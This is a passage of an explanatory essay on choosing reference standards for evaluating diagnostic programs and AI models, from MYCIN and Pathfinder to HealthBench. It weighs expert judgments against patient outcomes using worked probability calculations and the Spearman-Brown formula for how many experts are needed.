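| MYCIN, meningitis | Eight specialists from elsewhere | Patient summaries and ten unlabeled prescriptions | Advice that follows the specialty journals | 10 | Yes, because they also graded each other's advice |
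| Pathfinder 1988, descriptive | Nathwani | The list of findings | Methods that match his unaided reasoning | 24 | No |
| Pathfinder 1988, informed | Nathwani | The findings and three methods' answers | Any method that swayed him | 24 | No |
| Pathfinder 1991 | Nathwani | The list of findings | The version with his newer opinions | 53 | No |
| PROSPECTOR on random networks | Nobody (calculated from probability theory) | The complete joint distribution | Methods built on probability | 3,475 | No |
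| Internal medicine programs | Pathologists | Autopsies | Programs that do well on difficult published cases | 20 | No, but it could outscore the treating doctors |
| Parsers | Trained students | One parser's draft | The parser that wrote the draft | 360 sentences | No |
| Knee X-rays, original labels | The repository's readers | The X-rays | A classifier trained on the labels | 50 | No |
| Knee X-rays, new grades | One radiologist and two residents | The X-rays | Readers equally quick to see disease | 50, of which 27 clear | No |
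| HealthBench | 262 physicians | The conversations | Long, detailed replies | 5,000 | Yes |
| Judges of AI responses about news | Two experts, with a senior expert for disputes | The responses and written standards | Judges built on the same standards | 99–159 per standard | It could outscore either of the two experts |

The smallest tests took the most expert time. Yu and colleagues called the small number of meningitis cases their study's main limitation and attributed it to the time the judges needed. Heckerman and Nathwani spent about 60 hours on the utilities alone for their 53 cases.

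An outcome standard would have taken less of the experts' time, but luck can decide a test with few outcomes. With 24 or 53 cases, luck may matter more or less than the expert's mistakes, depending on how wrong the expert is.

### Luck against the expert's error

None of the studies in the table calculates how many cases are enough. The calculation below is a simple model with invented numbers.

Two methods, A and B, estimate the probability that a certain kind of patient has a disease. A gives p and B gives q, while the true chance is r and the expert gives e. Each method's score is its squared error, so the lower score wins. On the expert standard, the difference is:

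A's score − B's score = (p − e)² − (q − e)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2e)

On an outcome standard, each patient either has the disease (1) or doesn't (0). The expected difference is the same expression with r in place of e:

(p − q)(p + q − 2r)

This is the true difference, which the evaluator would like to know. With only n patients, the measured difference will miss it by chance. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

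2|p − q| × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The expert standard involves no luck, but it misses the true difference by 2|p − q| × |r − e| however many cases there are. Squaring both misses and canceling what they have in common shows that the expert standard has the smaller mean squared error as long as:

n < r(1 − r) / (r − e)²

Suppose the true chance is 0.7, A gives 0.7, and B gives 0.5. The true difference is −0.04, in A's favor. The table shows what happens with experts of different quality.

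| Expert's answer | A's score minus B's | Winner | Cases beyond which outcomes have the smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | −0.032 | A | 525 |
| 0.65 | −0.02 | A | 84 |
| 0.60 | 0 | Tie | 21 |
| 0.55 | +0.02 | B | 9 |
| 0.50 | +0.04 | B | 5 |

If the expert says 0.65, the right method wins, but by half the true margin. If the expert says 0.55, the wrong method, B, wins, and it would still win after 1,000 cases because the expert makes the same mistake in each one.

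With 24 outcomes, A wins if at least 15 of the patients have the disease, which happens about 85% of the time. With 100 outcomes, A wins about 98% of the time. So compared with waiting for the outcomes, an evaluator with 24 cases would do better to trust the expert who says 0.65 and much worse to trust the expert who says 0.55.

The limits in the last column apply to estimating the size of the gap between the methods, and can mislead an evaluator who only wants to know which method is better. With the expert who says 0.55, the expert standard has the smaller mean squared error for up to nine cases, yet it favors the wrong method every time. A single outcome would favor the right one 70% of the time. The expert standard favors the wrong method when the expert's answer and the true probability are on opposite sides of the midpoint between the two methods' answers, which is 0.6 here.

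Methods that give closer answers are harder to tell apart on either standard. If B gave 0.65 instead of 0.5, the midpoint between A and B would be 0.675, and even the expert who says 0.65 would choose B. The evaluator would need roughly 900 cases for A to win on outcomes 95% of the time, compared with about 60 when B gives 0.5.

In the 1988 Pathfinder test, the weights that Heckerman gave the cases could have left his average no more precise than one over four equally weighted cases. With four outcomes, A wins only 65% of the time. But most of his cases were fairly clear-cut, and outcomes are less noisy when the diagnosis is nearly certain. If the true chance is 0.95 and the expert is off by 0.05, outcomes have a smaller error than the expert once there are more than 19 cases, instead of 84. The confirmed diagnoses might therefore have been more useful than the small sample suggests, at least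 for finding large differences.

### An expert who has seen the answers

An informed standard changes e. Suppose the expert would have said 0.65 unaided, and then moves halfway towards whatever is on the sheet.

| What the expert moves towards | Informed answer | A's score minus B's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided) | 0.65 | −0.02 | A |
| A's answer alone | 0.675 | −0.03 | A |
| B's answer alone | 0.575 | +0.01 | B |
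| The average of A and B | 0.625 | −0.01 | A |
| The average of A, B and a third method that gives 0.3 | 0.575 | +0.01 | B |

If the expert sees only B's answer, moving just over a third of the way towards it is enough to reverse the result. If the expert sees both answers and is influenced equally by each, A still wins, but by half the margin. An expert who moves towards the average of the two answers can approach a tie but can't reverse the result, because the winner changes only past that average.

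With three methods, that protection disappears. In the last row, the third method has by far the worst score, but it lowers the average enough for B to beat A. Pathfinder's sheets had three columns, and the naive Dempster-Shafer column was usually the flattest, so the average of the three was probably closer to odds-likelihood than to simple Bayes. If Nathwani drifted towards the average, this could have deprived simple Bayes of a win but is unlikely to have given it one. He could still have been drawn to the simple Bayes column rather than the average.

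Showing an expert the answers is useful because it may remind them of something they overlooked. Suppose an expert who would have said 0.55 sees A's 0.7, remembers a finding, and changes their answer to 0.65. The right method now wins, and the limit rises from nine cases to 84. But an expert who gave way to A by the same amount would also have ended up at 0.65. The evaluator can't tell from the numbers which happened, so it helps to ask for a written reason whenever an answer changes.

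### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the expert makes the same error in every case. If the errors vary at random from case to case, the random part averages out, as luck does. If the expert's answers average 0.65 but vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit falls only slightly, from 84 cases to (0.21 − 0.01) / 0.0025 = 80. If the expert's errors were entirely random and varied less than the outcomes, the expert would be a better standard than outcomes for any number of cases.

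An expert's errors can favor the worse method even when they average zero. Suppose an expert is always too cautious, saying 0.55 when the true chance is 0.7 and 0.45 when it is 0.3. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the expert's average error is zero. Now suppose method A always gives the true chance and method B always gives 0.5. Judged against the expert, B wins in both kinds of case, because B is too cautious as well. Its answer is 0.05 from the expert's, while A's is 0.15 away. An expert's errors do the most damage when they go in the same direction as one method's errors.

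The model also assumes that every patient has the same true chance of disease, that the methods give the same answers for all of them, and that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's. Real test sets mix easy and hard cases. The formulas still work for each group of similar patients, but a single limit for the whole test would only be a rough guide.

The outcomes also have to be correct, and r has to be the chance of disease given the information the methods received. In Pathfinder, the methods received another pathologist's list of findings, including its mistakes. If the list wrongly reports a finding, it will mislead both the program and any expert who believes it. Squared error is also only one way of scoring. If only the resulting diagnosis matters, A and B could lead to the same treatment, and the difference between them would then be zero.

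### How many experts are enough

Asking more experts reduces the effect of each one's individual errors. The number an evaluator needs depends on the experts' reliability, which is the share of the variation in their answers that they have in common. Reliability ranges from 0, where the answers have nothing in common, to 1, where it makes no difference which expert answers.

Suppose a single expert's reliability is ρ, so individual quirks account for the remaining 1 − ρ. Averaging the answers of k experts keeps the common part and divides the variation from quirks by k. The reliability of the average is then:

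ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. *Spearman-Brown formula* (Evans, 2021) uses it to plot how a psychological test becomes more reliable with more items, and the formula also applies with experts in place of items.

The number of experts varies widely with the task. In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999) had 24 physicians read chest X-ray reports and judge whether certain conditions were present. A single physician's reliability averaged 0.80 across conditions and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. Judgments about pneumonia were among the least reliable, and those about a collapsed lung were among the most. An earlier study of a more complex task had found a reliability of only 0.19.

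The table applies the formula to these figures and to two of the earlier cases. The MYCIN judges agreed on 59.1% of prescriptions, where chance alone would give about 50%, which implies a kappa of about 0.18. The knee panel's published kappa is 0.38. The table treats both kappas as reliabilities, which is an approximation.

| Task | One expert's reliability | Experts needed for 0.70 | Experts needed for 0.95 |
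|---|---|---|---|
| Finding conditions in X-ray reports | 0.80 | 1 | 5 |
| Deciding whether a knee has osteoarthritis | 0.38 | 4 | 31 |
| The earlier, more complex task | 0.19 | 10 | 81 |
| Judging meningitis prescriptions | 0.18 | 11 | 87 |

Hripcsak and colleagues estimate that a reliability of 0.95 takes six experts on average, slightly more than the five in the table, possibly because they averaged over the conditions. A condition where a single expert has a reliability of 0.67 needs ten. The eight MYCIN judges together had a reliability of about 0.63 on any one prescription. Three experts is a common choice, as in the knee panel and in *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*. On a task where a single expert has a reliability of 0.19, however, three together would reach only 0.41.

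Measurements from another field fit the formula well. In *Better Together*, raters scored reports against US standards for intelligence analysis. The average reliability was 0.50 with two raters, 0.61 with three and 0.90 with 15. Based on the figure for two raters, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for 15. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers usually use almost the same calculation to find the reliability of an average.

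An evaluator who only wants a system's overall score can use fewer experts, because individual experts' quirks average out over cases as well as over experts. Hripcsak and colleagues concluded that one physician, once tested for reliability, could write a good enough standard for overall scores on their task, but they recommended six for judging a system case by case.

More experts don't remove an error that they all share. The formula counts a shared error as agreement, so the error raises the experts' reliability. The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* notes that two measurements can agree without either being right. Hripcsak and colleagues saw a systematic difference of this kind between their two sites and traced it to changes in the definitions of the conditions. Recruiting more physicians at one site would not have revealed that the other site used different definitions.

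In the example with methods A and B, asking more experts can make the wrong result more likely. Suppose that A should win, but experts' answers follow a bell curve around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A wins if the answer is above 0.6, which has a 31% chance of happening with one expert and a 6% chance with the average of ten. If the answers centered on 0.65 instead, asking ten experts rather than one would reduce the chance of a wrong result from 31% to 6%. The evaluator can't tell from the experts' agreement which situation applies.

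It helps to choose experts with different training and to keep the system's builders off the panel. Heckerman's group was exploring how to combine the beliefs of two or more experts in one knowledge base. That could make a program less dependent on one person's quirks, but if the same experts also wrote the standard, the program and the standard would still share any errors those experts had in common.

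### Choosing with a few dozen cases

*Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance* focuses on when an evaluation should use experts at all. Checking first whether outcomes are available is worthwhile even for a small test. A few dozen outcomes are usually too noisy to rank similar methods, but they can reveal a serious mistake that the experts share, as in the tuberculous meningitis case. They are also easy to collect if the patients' records already contain them.

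The main standard for a small test should usually be the unaided answers of several experts who didn't supply the system's knowledge. The experts should hand in these answers before they see any output, because the judges in the MYCIN study were able to turn the page and look ahead. If they have time, they can then see all the systems' outputs, unlabeled, and answer again. The evaluator should report the results from both rounds. If the test compares two methods and the winner changes between rounds, either one method's answer influenced the experts more than the other's or the experts thought of something new. Their written reasons may show which.

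An evaluator can also calculate how wrong the experts would have to be to reverse the result. For two methods scored by squared error, this is the average gap between their scores divided by twice the average distance between their answers. With the expert who says 0.65, it is 0.02 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.05. If the expert's answers err toward A's by more than five percentage points on average, B is the better method. Few experts can promise that accuracy, so the evaluator should call this result uncertain, even though every case favors A. The result would be much more certain if it took an error of more than 20 points to reverse it.

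The rules of probability are useful for finding contradictions in an expert's answers, such as probabilities that add up to 150%. They are less suitable for correcting those answers when one of the methods being tested follows the same rules.

Experts' time is best spent on cases where the methods disagree, since the other cases can't show which method is better. The evaluator can find these cases before recruiting any experts. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes how William Clancey and Gregory Cooper varied MYCIN's certainty factors widely and found that its decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed. A panel asked to compare those versions would have had almost nothing to judge. Cases selected this way are unrepresentative, so the evaluator needs a separate random sample to estimate how often each method is right.

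A short questionnaire also leaves time for more cases. The MYCIN team recommended a quick form that asks experts about only the two or three most important issues. With a form like this, the team completed the meningitis study in less than half the time the second study had taken.

### Choosing with hundreds of cases

Where outcomes exist, they should be the main standard for a large test. In the example, outcomes become more accurate than the expert after 84 cases if the expert's error is five percentage points, and after 21 if it is ten. To match the outcomes of 500 cases, an expert would have to be accurate to about two points. But the outcomes must come from the kind of patient the system will see, because a large number of unusual published cases gives a precise answer only about unusual cases.

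Evaluators can also use outcomes to test the experts. Suppose an expert gives 100 patients a 55% chance of a disease and 70 of them turn out to have it. The standard error is about five points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The evaluator then has reason to distrust that expert's similar estimates in cases without outcomes. With 24 patients, the standard error is about nine points, so the same gap could be chance.

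For translation, political neutrality and many kinds of advice, there may be no outcome to wait for. In that case, the best use of a large budget is to spread the cases over many experts, with enough overlap to measure how often they disagree. The eight meningitis judges each read the same ten cases. With two judges per case, the same amount of reading could have covered 40 cases, although the Stanford doctors would have had to prescribe for four times as many patients. Experts should answer the test cases from scratch, because correcting one system's drafts gives that system an advantage that adding more cases doesn't reduce.

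A large test can still contain few of the cases that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that performance dropped by a third in the worst case and remained unreliable in emergencies. If one conversation in 50 is an emergency, a test of 1,000 conversations contains only 20 emergencies. To measure how a model handles them, an evaluator should either collect more emergency conversations or treat those 20 as a small test, using several experts and calculating how large the experts' error would have to be to change the result.
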